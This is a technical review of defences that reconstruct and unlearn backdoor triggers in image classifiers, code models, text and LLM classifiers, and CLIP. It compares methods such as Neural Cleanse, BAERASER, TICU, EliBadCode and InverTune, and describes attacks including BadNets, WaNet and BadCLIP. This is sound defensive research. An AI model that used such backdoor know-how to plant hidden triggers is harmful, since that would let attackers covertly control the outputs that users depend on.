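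On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded.

Unlearning cut the true trigger's success rate on the same model to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues argue that pruning needs a closer match between the reconstructed and true triggers, while in unlearning, training determines which weights change. This is plausible given the activations, since pruning removes whole neurons in order of rank and can miss those that matter most to the true trigger. Unlearning changes weights in proportion to activation, so even partial activation of the backdoor's neurons has some effect.

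The case shows that a poor trigger can ruin pruning, but it doesn't show that a poor trigger is good enough for unlearning, because clean images alone cut the rate to 10.91%.

Neuron overlap did not fully predict how well a simpler defence worked either. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects any input that strongly activates the same neurons as the reconstructed trigger. When they set it to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% in one Trojan Attack model and 28.5% in the other, even though those two models had almost the same overlap.

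### Feature distance and the target label

Xu and colleagues compared six reconstruction methods on feature distance and target detection. For feature distance, they added the reconstructed trigger to clean images and measured how far their features were from those of images with the true trigger. For target detection, they trained ten models with different target labels, ran each method five times on each model, and counted how often the model's most common label for the altered images was the true target. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

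Each cell gives the distance and then the percentage of trials that found the target:

| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware | Label-consistent | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8.20, 100 | 6.49, 100 | 0.41, 16 | 0.09, 18 | 0.09, 100 | 11.75, 16 |
| Pixel | 71.12, 100 | 3.24, 100 | 0.36, 16 | 0.10, 16 | 0.14, 100 | 12.31, 22 |
| THTP | 24.51, 100 | 5.39, 96 | 0.31, 28 | 0.09, 24 | 0.11, 94 | 12.24, 18 |
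| FeatureRE | 22.52, 82 | 33.10, 92 | 0.85, 18 | 0.13, 22 | 0.24, 88 | 11.79, 16 |
| UNICORN | 18.34, 100 | 2.19, 96 | 0.50, 86 | 0.09, 18 | 0.37, 100 | 12.38, 34 |
| BTI-DBF | 7.81, 100 | 1.79, 100 | 0.15, 100 | 0.03, 100 | 0.09, 100 | 6.38, 98 |

The three pixel methods almost always found the target for BadNets, Blended and label-consistent attacks, but did little better than guessing on the other three. UNICORN found the target in only 34% of trials on BppAttack, which is surprising because its triggers for that attack worked on 99.33% of unseen images in the original UNICORN paper.

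The two measures often give conflicting results. On BadNets, Pixel's distance was nine times that of BTI-DBF, but both methods found the target every time. On Input-Aware, Neural Cleanse had a distance of only 0.09 but found the target in 18% of trials. Xu and colleagues noticed such cases and left the explanation to future work.

One possible explanation is that distance also penalises a trigger for activating the backdoor too strongly. Suppose the true trigger raises a backdoor feature from 0 to 10. A reconstruction that raises it to 30 is 20 away from the true value, while a pattern that does nothing is only 10 away. The reconstruction scores worse, even though it would be far more useful for unlearning.

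Xu and colleagues do not give the distance between clean images and images with the true trigger, which would show the score for a useless pattern. Without that baseline, a distance of 0.09 on Input-Aware can't be compared with 8.20 on BadNets.

On GTSRB and the ImageNet subset, too, the method that reliably found the target did not always have the smallest distance. BTI-DBF found the target in at least 94% of trials for all ten combinations of dataset and attack, but another method had a smaller distance in four of them.

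### Do these measures predict removal?

FeatureRE is the only one of the five older methods that Xu and colleagues also used for repair. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which it found the target, followed by the ASR after repair:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82, 35.42 | 100, 100.00 | 92, 48.82 |
| Blended | 92, 40.50 | 92, 100.00 | 88, 99.99 |
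| WaNet | 18, 0.02 | 32, 11.23 | 34, 5.39 |
| Input-Aware | 22, 0.39 | 24, 0.00 | 22, 27.48 |
| Label-consistent | 88, 10.49 | not tested | not tested |
| BppAttack | 16, 100.00 | 12, 62.98 | 18, 99.65 |

Finding the target did not predict removal. The average ASR after repair was higher in the seven cases where FeatureRE found the target in more than 80% of trials (62%) than in the other nine (34%).

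This doesn't rule out target detection as a guide to unlearning, because the test uses FeatureRE's altered images, which its repair doesn't use. For WaNet, the mask could have selected the right features even though the images failed to activate the backdoor.

It is more informative to keep the repair the same and change only the trigger. Xu and colleagues did this when they removed the benign-feature mask from BTI-DBF and still fine-tuned the model on the generator's images. Each cell below gives the result with the mask and then without it, on CIFAR-10:

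| Attack | Feature distance | Target found (%) | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.81, 8.33 | 100, 68 | 1.36, 35.08 |
| Blended | 1.79, 1.53 | 100, 42 | 7.92, 18.58 |
| WaNet | 0.15, 0.41 | 100, 24 | 0.94, 28.39 |
| Input-Aware | 0.03, 0.13 | 100, 22 | 1.22, 33.87 |
| Label-consistent | 0.09, 0.09 | 100, 58 | 1.11, 16.50 |
| BppAttack | 6.38, 10.34 | 98, 44 | 5.02, 84.44 |

(The paper gives 4.51% instead of 1.11% for the label-consistent attack in another table, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

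For all six attacks, the version that found the target more often also removed the backdoor better. Feature distance predicted the better version for four of them, but it was the same for both versions on the label-consistent attack and predicted the wrong one on Blended.

Target detection was much less useful for predicting how much of the backdoor would remain. Without the mask, the generator found the target more often for BadNets than for Blended, but the ASR after repair was almost twice as high for BadNets. Across the six attacks, the detection rate and the ASR after repair were almost uncorrelated.

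These repairs were not compared with repairs using clean images alone, so we can't tell whether the poor triggers helped. In the *BAN* experiments, clean images alone reduced the ASR to 1.10% for WaNet and 0.46% for Input-Aware, whereas these repairs left it at 28.39% and 33.87% without the mask. The models and training settings differed, but using a poor trigger could be less effective than using clean images alone.

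### The same repair with and without the true trigger

A perfect reconstruction would be the true trigger, so repairing a model with the true trigger shows how much a better search could improve the repair. In the Neural Cleanse experiments and those of Qiao and colleagues, a perfect reconstruction would have lowered ASR by only one to three more points on average, but all of those models had patch or watermark triggers.

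Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, made a different comparison. They repaired models with the true trigger and then with no trigger at all. Their method edits the weights directly:

1. They run a few hundred images through the model, stamped with the true trigger if they know it and clean if they don't, and average the activations.
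2. In each of the later layers, they convert every activation to z, its distance from the layer's mean in standard deviations.
3. They multiply the corresponding weights by 1 − 0.5z. An activation one standard deviation above the mean halves the weight, and one two standard deviations above sets it to zero.
4. They can then fine-tune the model for one epoch on clean images and, if they know the trigger, for another on stamped images.

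The edit alone usually brought the ASR close to zero, but largely because the model stopped using the target label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images of the target class fell to 0% with the trigger and 0.14% without it. The comparison is therefore more meaningful after fine-tuning. Each of the last two columns gives the ASR and then the accuracy on the target class, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | ASR before | True trigger known | No trigger |
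|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.99 | 0.41, 96.09 | 67.30, 98.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.53 | 9.79, 42.07 | 23.09, 55.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 93.84 | 4.13, 41.27 | 20.30, 58.78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 96.25 | 4.36, 65.50 | 92.17, 57.83 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3 | 95.67 | 26.28, 49.18 | 84.69, 46.51 |

The table leaves out three models whose accuracy on the target class stayed below 8%, since their low ASRs mean little.

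The true trigger helped in all five models. In VGG-16, the edit had cut the ASR to zero both with and without the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean images alone then restored the backdoor almost completely, while adding stamped images held the ASR to 4.36%. The edit had evidently suppressed the backdoor together with the target class.

Hsieh and colleagues' experiment measures how much a perfect trigger helps compared with no trigger. They did not test a reconstructed one. The runs with the trigger also had an extra epoch of fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

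### Deciding when to trust the trigger

A defender can't calculate neuron overlap or feature distance without the true trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) instead uses the size of the reconstructed mask to decide whether to unlearn the trigger.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer weights. It freezes a layer's weights W, adds the product of two much smaller matrices, BA, and trains only B and A. For a 512-by-512 layer, W has 262,144 weights, while B and A together have 8,192 at rank 8.

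To find the target label, Arazzi and Nocera train one of these adapters towards each class. They expect the target class to need an unusually small change that points in much the same direction as W, because the model has already learned a shortcut to that class. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the top-ranked class was the true target in 86.7% of models.

They then run a Neural Cleanse search for that label from several random starting points and keep the smallest mask. If the mask is compact, they stamp the pattern on clean images and train an adapter on both the stamped and unstamped images, with their correct labels. If the mask is diffuse, they assume the search has failed and fine-tune on clean images only. The mask was compact in about 71% of the settings they tested.

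They argue that a trigger covering the whole image uses many of the same features as clean images, so clean fine-tuning should weaken it. Earlier experiments support this for WaNet but not for Blended, whose ASR stayed above 80% after clean fine-tuning in two of the comparisons. A defender without a good trigger can also use *Selective Amnesia* (2022), which first trains the model on randomly labelled images to make it forget both the backdoor and its normal task, then retrains it with correct labels.

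A small mask doesn't prove that the reconstruction is good either. The reconstructed mask for Trojan Square was 9% of the size of the true one, but the two triggers activated few of the same neurons. Small patches can also fool models that have no planted backdoor.

In models where Arazzi and Nocera had identified the target correctly, their repair left an average ASR of 19.9% and a median of 9.7%. Average clean accuracy was 78.2%, higher than with the four other repair methods they tested. I-BAU left a lower average ASR of 8.3%, but clean accuracy was only 54.6%.

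The average ASR is much higher than the median because the backdoor mostly survived in a small group of models with large masks. Under the method's rule, these models should have received only clean fine-tuning, so that fallback seems to be the weaker part of the method. BadNets on CIFAR-100 still had an average ASR of 46.1%, even though its trigger is a patch, which should suit the search.

Their test on Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a faint trigger over the whole image, shows how much the target label matters. In a ResNet-18 model, their method narrowed the target to four candidates. Unlearning the trigger for the true target lowered the ASR by 54 points, while unlearning the triggers for the other three did not lower it. In a VGG-19 model, the true target was not among the candidates, and the final ASR was 76.2%.

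The ResNet-18 result also casts doubt on the mask rule. Arazzi and Nocera report that the search returned a large, diffuse mask for every class in these models, so a defender following the rule would use clean fine-tuning. But clean fine-tuning doesn't depend on which class the defender suspects, so it can't be the reason only one candidate worked. They must have trained on the diffuse patterns, and the pattern for the true target was good enough to weaken the backdoor.

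They chose between the four candidates by checking which repair lowered the attack success rate with the true trigger. A real defender can't do this, because she doesn't have the true trigger. She could test with the reconstructed trigger instead, but on Trojan Square that test would have missed a backdoor that still worked 87.3% of the time.

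## Which labels should stamped images carry, and how many images should be stamped?

Neural Cleanse gives stamped images their correct labels. A defender can instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, or push it away from the target label without specifying another label. The choice affects which label a triggered image gets after the repair, and you can't tell that label from the ASR alone.

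### Three training signals

Let x be a clean image with correct label y, and x′ the same image with the stamp. The model assigns probabilities p to the labels of x and q to the labels of x′. If t is the target label, the defender can minimise any of these losses on the stamped image:

| Training signal | Loss |
|---|---|
| Correct label | −log q_y |
| The model's own prediction for x | Σₖ pₖ·log(pₖ/qₖ) |
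| Gradient ascent | log q_t |

The first is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. The third is minus the cross-entropy for the target label. Papers call it gradient ascent because minimizing it raises the loss that the attacker's training lowered.

Suppose a model has three labels. It gives a clean stop sign 95% for "stop", 4% for "yield" and 1% for "speed limit". With the stamp, the probabilities are 2%, 8% and 90%, so "speed limit" is the target. One training step changes the three scores in these proportions:

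| Training signal | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +0.98 | −0.08 | −0.90 |
| Own prediction (p held fixed) | +0.93 | −0.04 | −0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.10 |

The first two signals have almost the same effect. Gradient ascent raises "yield" four times as much as "stop" because it divides the increase among the other labels in proportion to their current probabilities. On its own, it would teach the model to call the stamped stop sign a yield sign.

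Gradient ascent doesn't penalise a repaired model for giving a stamped image another wrong label. For example, one model might give a stamped stop sign 95% for "stop", 4% for "yield" and 1% for "speed limit", while another gives 4% for "stop", 95% for "yield" and 1% for "speed limit". The correct-label loss is 0.05 for the first model and 3.2 for the second, and the KL divergence is 0 and 2.9 respectively. The gradient-ascent loss is −4.6 for both.

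The strength of the push against the target class also changes differently during training. With correct labels, it is proportional to q_t, the model's probability for the target class, so it fades as the repair succeeds. With gradient ascent, it is proportional to 1 − q_t, so it starts weak and grows. Because log q_t has no lower limit, gradient ascent can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped choosing the target. Shared Adversarial Unlearning also uses a loss without a replacement label, but its push fades as the repair succeeds.

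Training on the model's own predictions for the clean images works without labels, but it also copies the model's mistakes. If the model already mistakes a clean stop sign for a yield sign, it learns to make the same mistake when the sign is stamped.

### What if the guessed target is wrong?

The first two losses don't use the target label t. Guessing t wrong can still lead the defender to a useless trigger, like the "yield" patch in the previous section, but training with correct labels doesn't teach the model anything false.

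With gradient ascent, a wrong guess about the target label can make the backdoor worse. Suppose the defender's pattern activates the backdoor, but she thinks the target is "yield" when it is "speed limit". In the example, a step of gradient ascent then lowers the score for "yield" by 0.92, raises "stop" by 0.02 and raises "speed limit" by 0.90. She can avoid this by checking which label the model gives to images with her pattern.

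### BAERASER: gradient ascent with a penalty

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, built a complete repair around gradient ascent and called it BAERASER. (They are not the group behind *Fine-Pruning*.)

BAERASER finds its triggers with MESA, the generator method of Qiao and colleagues. It runs MESA for every label. If the resulting patterns make the model predict that label often enough, BAERASER stores the stamped images with that label. The defender therefore doesn't have to pick a single target label.

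This step may also keep patches that are not real triggers, since Tao and colleagues found patches in clean models that worked on many unseen images. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that the step keeps only real triggers because adversarial noise affects just one image.

The repair then minimises

α·[ ℓ(y, f(x)) − ℓ(t, f(x′)) ] + β·Σₖ ωₖ·|θₖ − θₖ⁰|

where θₖ is one of the model's weights and θₖ⁰ its value before the repair. The first term preserves the answers on clean images, and the second is gradient ascent on the stored triggers. The third makes it costly to move weights that matter for clean images. The factor ωₖ is the size of the slope of the average clean loss with respect to θₖ. If that slope is 0.5 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving the first costs fifty times as much.

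BAERASER recalculates ωₖ at every step. The clean loss usually starts near its minimum, so its slopes are small and the weights can change freely. If the repair begins to lower clean accuracy, the slopes increase and the penalty grows stronger.

The tests used ResNet-18 models with BadNets, Trojan Attack and IMC, a newer attack that draws on adversarial examples. The triggers were 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and the defender had 5% of the clean data. The most useful comparison is with the repair by Qiao and colleagues, which also draws its triggers from MESA but trains on correct labels. The table gives the average ASR and then clean accuracy, in per cent (Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes):

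| Dataset | Before repair | Correct labels | BAERASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.74, 98.76 | 39.75, 96.96 | 0.87, 98.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.72, 99.13 | 46.19, 96.29 | 1.22, 98.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.26, 83.92 | 45.49, 71.07 | 8.18, 74.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.17, 54.78 | 49.32, 45.34 | 7.68, 48.28 |

Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average over the four datasets, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' claim of a loss of less than 5%, but on CIFAR-10 the average loss was 9.2 points and the worst was 13.5. The attack success rate fell by 95 points on average, though they state 98% or 99% in different places.

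BAERASER clearly did better than the correct-label repair, but the labels may not be the only reason, because the correct-label repair had no weight penalty. The gap was small for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 9% to 11% after the correct-label repair and 5% to 8% after BAERASER. The gap was much larger for Trojan Attack and IMC, where the rate was 58% to 75% after the correct-label repair and 6% to 13% after BAERASER.

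The correct-label results for Trojan Attack are suspiciously poor. Even on MNIST, unlearning with correct labels left an attack success rate of about 53%, whereas training on clean images alone almost removed both Trojan Attack backdoors in the Neural Cleanse experiments. The default settings may not have suited these models. A proper test would change only the label and keep the triggers, the penalty and the number of steps the same.

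A heavier weight penalty preserves more accuracy but removes less of the backdoor. For IMC on CIFAR-10, raising the penalty ratio β/α from 0.001 to 100 increased clean accuracy after repair from 64.56% to 73.17%, but it also increased the ASR from 1.03% to 20.17%. Even with the heavier penalty, accuracy was 11 points below that of the original model. Gradient ascent is probably not the main cause of this loss, because the repair with correct labels lost slightly more accuracy.

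BAERASER's stated goal is to give triggered images their real labels, but its loss on stamped images doesn't use those labels. Liu and colleagues show a few example images whose predictions became correct within eight steps. In their main results they report only the attack success rate (ASR), so we don't know how many triggered images ended up with another wrong label.

### Moving the trigger to another label

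Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in practice in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. When they repaired text classifiers by plain gradient ascent, the trigger stopped producing the target label but began to push texts towards other classes, which they call trigger shifting. Their remedy, robust gradient ascent (RGA), adds a penalty that changes during training and limits how far the ascent goes.

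Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show that gradient ascent often fails at machine unlearning in general because the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent. A stamped image is an extreme case, since it is identical to the clean image outside the patch. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent can remove a backdoor from CLIP, a model that links images with text, but is unstable and can greatly reduce clean accuracy.

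### TICU: the same answer with and without the trigger

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, use the model's own predictions instead. Their method, TICU, is for text classifiers, where the trigger may be a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. For a clean text x and its triggered version x′, it minimises

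ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ₁·[KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)] + λ₂·[1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))] + λ₃·‖θ − θ⁰‖²

where h(x) contains the features of x, and cos is cosine similarity. The second term makes the two predictions agree, and the third does the same for the features. The last keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model. The coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.1 and 0.05.

The predictions p and q can both change during training. A model that also gave clean texts the target label would satisfy the second term, but the first term prevents this because it contains the correct label.

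When the predictions for x and x′ nearly agree, the trigger can have only a limited effect. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any label's probability between x and x′ to √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points when the KL divergence is 0.02. Chapagain and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee removal, because training covers only the triggers that the defender has.

#### Does TICU need to know the trigger?

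The method doesn't need the true trigger, but the experiments relied on the poisoned training set, which many defenders lack. A clustering tool called CUBE first picks out suspicious texts from that set. The defender then looks for words or phrases that are unusually common in them, or for a shared sentence structure, and inserts these into clean texts. Someone who has only downloaded a model would have to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which Chapagain and colleagues allow for but did not test.

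The TICU experiments also did not measure how accurately CUBE finds the poisoned texts or test TICU with perfect knowledge of which texts are poisoned. If a repair fails, the cause could be the estimated trigger or the training signal.

#### When a higher ASR goes with a better repair

The experiments covered five models, three datasets and three attacks, or 45 combinations. The main measure is the gap in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and a model trained from scratch on clean data. TICU beat the best rival on this measure in 30 combinations, but on attack success rate (ASR) in only 17. The second count may be 18, because one printed ASR of 60.30% is impossible given the accuracy beside it and may be a misprint for 6.03%.

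One case shows why the two measures disagree. A Llama 2 model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger is a rare sentence structure that makes it answer "positive". The best rival was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. After repair, the results in per cent were:

| Repair | ASR | Accuracy on triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 5.96 | 66.89 |
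| TICU | 19.96 | 79.35 |
| Training from scratch on clean data | not given | 78.99 |

About half of the test reviews are positive. NPO classified 94% of the triggered negative reviews correctly, so its overall accuracy implies that it got only about 40% of the positive ones right. That figure is a rough average, because NPO's accuracy varied greatly between its three runs. The trigger now made the model call positive reviews negative. For TICU, the same calculation gives about 80% on negative reviews and 79% on positive ones. We would expect about as many errors from an ordinary model, because the rewritten sentences are harder to classify.

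TICU did badly in some other cases. On a Mistral model that sorts news articles by topic, the same kind of trigger still had an ASR of 69.07% after TICU, and the best rival method did about as badly (68.55%).

Leaving out the last term in the loss raised the ASR from 9.33% to 40.93% in one case and from 47.55% to 89.54% in another. This is surprising, because a term that keeps the model close to its backdoored state might be expected to protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues say that the term prevents trigger shifting, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR counts only texts that receive the original target label. Removing the agreement between predictions also raised the ASR in every case they tried.

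The TICU experiments compared it with gradient ascent, RGA and NPO, but not with a repair that trained on the same triggered texts with their correct labels. They suggest that agreement works better than gradient ascent, but don't show that it works better than correct labels. BTI-DBF uses correct labels for the predictions and agreement for the features.

### Which labels should the defender repair?

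If the outlier test flags several labels, some of them are probably clean. Wang and colleagues unlearned the triggers for all the labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged, including the 23 in YouTube Face. This lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%, so wrongly flagging a label did little harm.

The opposite mistake, missing an infected label, is more serious, and the test makes it when many labels have backdoors. The test worked with at most 3 of the 10 labels infected in MNIST, 24 of the 65 in PubFig and 375 of the 1,283 in YouTube Face. Beyond those limits, the defender can repair every label without deciding which are infected. In the GTSRB model with a backdoor for all 43 labels, this cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. If Wang and colleagues used their usual procedure, they stamped each trigger on only about 16 images.

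Repairing every label requires completing a trigger search for each one, which is slow when there are many labels. It may also reduce accuracy, as happened on Tiny ImageNet when Iwahana and colleagues used the feature shifts of random labels instead of the target label's.

Correct labels make it easy to combine many triggers. A stop sign keeps the label "stop" whichever trigger it carries, so the training labels never conflict.

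The defender should also stamp images from the target class. If she stamps images at random from ten equally common classes, a tenth of them will have the target label, which is the right share for a pattern that carries no information about the class. If she leaves the target class out, the trigger appears only with other labels, and the model can learn that it means "not the target". With two classes, the trigger would then make the model predict the other class. NPO seems to have caused this error in the film reviews.

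Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. When a stamped image truly belongs to the target class, the loss pushes the model away from the correct label. Liu and colleagues show one example in which BAERASER still kept the correct label, which they attribute to the weight penalty.

### EliBadCode: reconstructing a trigger in program code

Few published studies measure how the share of stamped inputs affects the result. Wang and colleagues say it makes little difference but give no figures. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the stamped share in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, but on models that read program code. One of these models decides whether a piece of code has a defect, and its backdoor makes it answer "non-defective" when the function is named testo_init.

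Their method, EliBadCode, can't adjust a trigger gradually as Neural Cleanse adjusts colours, because code consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words). It searches for a name made of five tokens:

1. It removes tokens that can't appear in a valid name. For the model CodeBERT and the language Java, this leaves 15,838 of 50,265 tokens.
2. It finds the name in each code sample that matters least to the model's answer and puts the trigger there. Ordinary adversarial changes work best in sensitive places, whereas a planted trigger works almost anywhere.
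3. It uses gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each token, tries 64 versions of the trigger with one random replacement each, and keeps the best. It repeats this 100 times.
4. It removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss noticeably.

Choosing insensitive places cut the search from 52 epochs to 25 without changing the final attack success rate. The last step, shortening the trigger, matters more for unlearning. When Sun and colleagues trained on all five tokens, accuracy was 60.98%, compared with 62.57% for the shortened trigger. Accuracy was only 54.92% on code that happened to contain the useless tokens.

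#### Which label does EliBadCode use?

The paper describes a method that gives triggered samples the target label and subtracts their loss during training, which is gradient ascent, but it reports using their correct labels in the experiments. The two approaches would be hard to tell apart on defective code, because with only two labels, pushing the model away from "non-defective" pushes it towards "defective". On non-defective code, they would push the model in opposite directions.

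For the CodeBERT defect detector, EliBadCode cut the ASR from 100% to 0.24%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of clean code left it at 98.80%, so the triggered samples were necessary. But EliBadCode trains only the last layer. If the clean fine-tuning was also limited to that layer, it was less likely to remove the backdoor than full fine-tuning would have been.

An ASR of 0.24% looks too low for a model that is unaffected by the trigger. Even without a backdoor, this detector was only 62.41% accurate, so it should classify a fair amount of defective code as non-defective, unless nearly all its mistakes are false alarms. The trigger may now make the model more likely to predict "defective". Accuracy on non-defective code with the trigger would show whether it does, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

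### How many inputs should carry the trigger?

In the sweep, stamping 20% of the clean samples, or about 218, was enough to remove the backdoor from CodeBERT. Stamping too many lowered clean accuracy, which Sun and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Neural Cleanse also stamps 20%, but other methods have used very different shares. Qiao and colleagues stamped 1% of their images, and BTI-DBF pairs every clean image with an altered one, so half of its training images carry a trigger.

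The effect of the share of stamped images is easy to confuse with the effect of the amount of clean data or the length of training. If a defender has n images, stamps a share r of them and trains for E epochs, the model processes r·n·E stamped images, counting repeats. With 2,500 images, a share of 20% and one epoch give 500 stamped images and 2,000 clean ones. A share of 1% and 20 epochs also give 500 stamped images, but 49,500 clean ones. If the stamped images stay the same throughout, the second schedule uses only 25 different ones, which the model might memorise instead of learning to ignore the trigger.

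Stamping a larger share also leaves fewer clean samples, unless the defender keeps a clean copy of each, as BTI-DBF does. The drop in accuracy in the EliBadCode sweep could therefore come from too little clean code rather than too many triggers. A larger share also gives the trigger more weight if the loss is a single average over clean and stamped samples, but if each group has its own average, as in EliBadCode's formula, the share changes only the variety of the stamped samples.

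The total amount of clean data has a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues varied it from 1% to 10% for BAERASER and found that more data gave better results, although 1%, or 500 images, still lowered the ASR substantially. Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it can also need very different amounts of data. EliBadCode uses 30 samples per class for reconstruction, which fails with fewer than 20, but it uses 10% of the training data for unlearning.

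## Does the method work on image-text, language and diffusion models?

Reconstruction and unlearning are easiest to apply to an image classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the defender can try each one as the target. Pixel values are continuous, so the defender can improve a candidate trigger in small steps. Each image stamped with the trigger also has one correct label, which the model can be trained to predict. Image-text, language and diffusion models each lack at least one of these properties.

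CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, has one network that turns images into lists of numbers called embeddings and another that does the same for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a mushroom", and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Because the user can write any captions, the model has no fixed list of classes that a backdoor could target.

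A language model reads discrete tokens, so a text trigger can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps. The code model CodeBERT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, far too many to try. The output is also harder to define. An image generator has no correct label for its output. A prompt to a language model has many acceptable replies and many harmful ones, so the defender has to decide which replies to prevent.

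### InverTune: finding the target first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, repair CLIP models in three steps. (They are not the group behind EliBadCode.)

They first look for the target label among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, and add it to 50,000 images. The label whose frequency rises most is the suspected target.

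The target label was "mushroom" in all six backdoored models, and in each its share of images rose more than any other label's, though by very different margins. For BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a patch specifically for CLIP, the share of images labelled "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points. For BadEncoder, which plants the backdoor directly in the image network, it rose by only 4.2 points, but the next label rose by just 0.6. For WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0.

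These results fit Mu and colleagues' claim that untargeted attacks tend to move towards the backdoor's target. They don't settle the dispute with Abad and colleagues, because a perturbation shared by all images differs from one made for each image.

Sun and colleagues argue that if the attacker's target is missing from the list, a related class will stand in for it. The agaric result makes this plausible for detection, but it doesn't show that unlearning a trigger reconstructed for "agaric" would remove a "mushroom" backdoor.

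The second step reconstructs a trigger with the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse. The search minimises four terms:

- a loss that brings the stamped image's embedding close to the target caption and away from other captions
- the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and the clean image
- the visible difference between the two images
- the L1 norm of the mask

The first two terms conflict, so the search has to find a pattern that changes the label while moving the image's embedding as little as possible. The resulting triggers produced the target label on 76% to 91% of images. The rate was 91% for WaNet, even though its trigger is a warp, which a mask and pattern can't reproduce.

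For the repair, they measure how much the trigger changes the average activations in each layer and keep the layers that change most. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, only the last group of layers qualified. Within those layers, they sort the neurons into two clusters by the size of the change and fine-tune only the more affected cluster. The loss is

Σ (a − a′)² + β·(s − s⁰)²

where a and a′ are a neuron's activations on the clean and stamped image, s is the similarity between a clean image and its caption, and s⁰ is that similarity before the repair. No label for the stamped image appears in the loss. The second term is essential, because a model could satisfy the first by responding identically to every image. With β at zero, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

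### Does InverTune need the reconstructed trigger?

Sun and colleagues ran the same repair with the universal perturbation from the first step in place of the reconstructed trigger. They also fine-tuned the models on 500,000 clean image-caption pairs. The table gives results on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Attack | ASR before | Clean pairs only | Universal perturbation | Reconstructed trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after InverTune |
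|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73 | 33.67 | 23.24 | 0.02 | 58.21, 56.12 |
| Blended | 96.35 | 64.10 | 89.92 | 0.14 | 58.74, 53.50 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 55.59 | 58.91 | 0.28 | 58.30, 54.27 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 58.38 | 25.74 | 0.09 | 58.64, 54.76 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 19.71 | 67.13 | 1.02 | 53.10, 55.84 |
| BadCLIP | 98.36 | 86.03 | 54.33 | 0.49 | 58.32, 55.25 |

(Their table for the comparison with the perturbation gives even lower figures for SIG and BadEncoder, 0.03% and 0.02%.)

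The perturbation had revealed the target in every model, but training on it left most of the backdoors working. This is stronger evidence for reconstruction than most of the classifier studies provide, because only the pattern changed, not the repair. It also shows that a pattern can identify the target label and still be a poor training example.

The ASR counts only the model's first choice, so a low ASR could mean that the target had only dropped to second place. When Sun and colleagues counted the target anywhere in the top ten, the rate after InverTune was still at most 3.4%. With the universal perturbation, it was 72% to 98%.

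The clean accuracy figures may make the method look slightly better than it is. Both methods were tested on ImageNet, but InverTune took its clean images from ImageNet's training set, while the fine-tuning baseline used captioned pictures from the web. But accuracy also held up when the model had to match photographs from another collection, MSCOCO, to their captions, falling from 71.3% to 69.6% for BadCLIP.

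### TBAR: strengthen the backdoor, then subtract the change

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* describes a method called TBAR, which gives stamped images the attacker's target label instead of the correct one. Fine-tuning on them strengthens the backdoor and moves the weights from θ to θ′. The defender then goes back to the original weights and moves them the other way:

θ_repaired = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

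If a weight rises from 2.0 to 2.1 during the fine-tuning and α is 3, the repaired weight is 1.7. The defender chooses α by trying several values.

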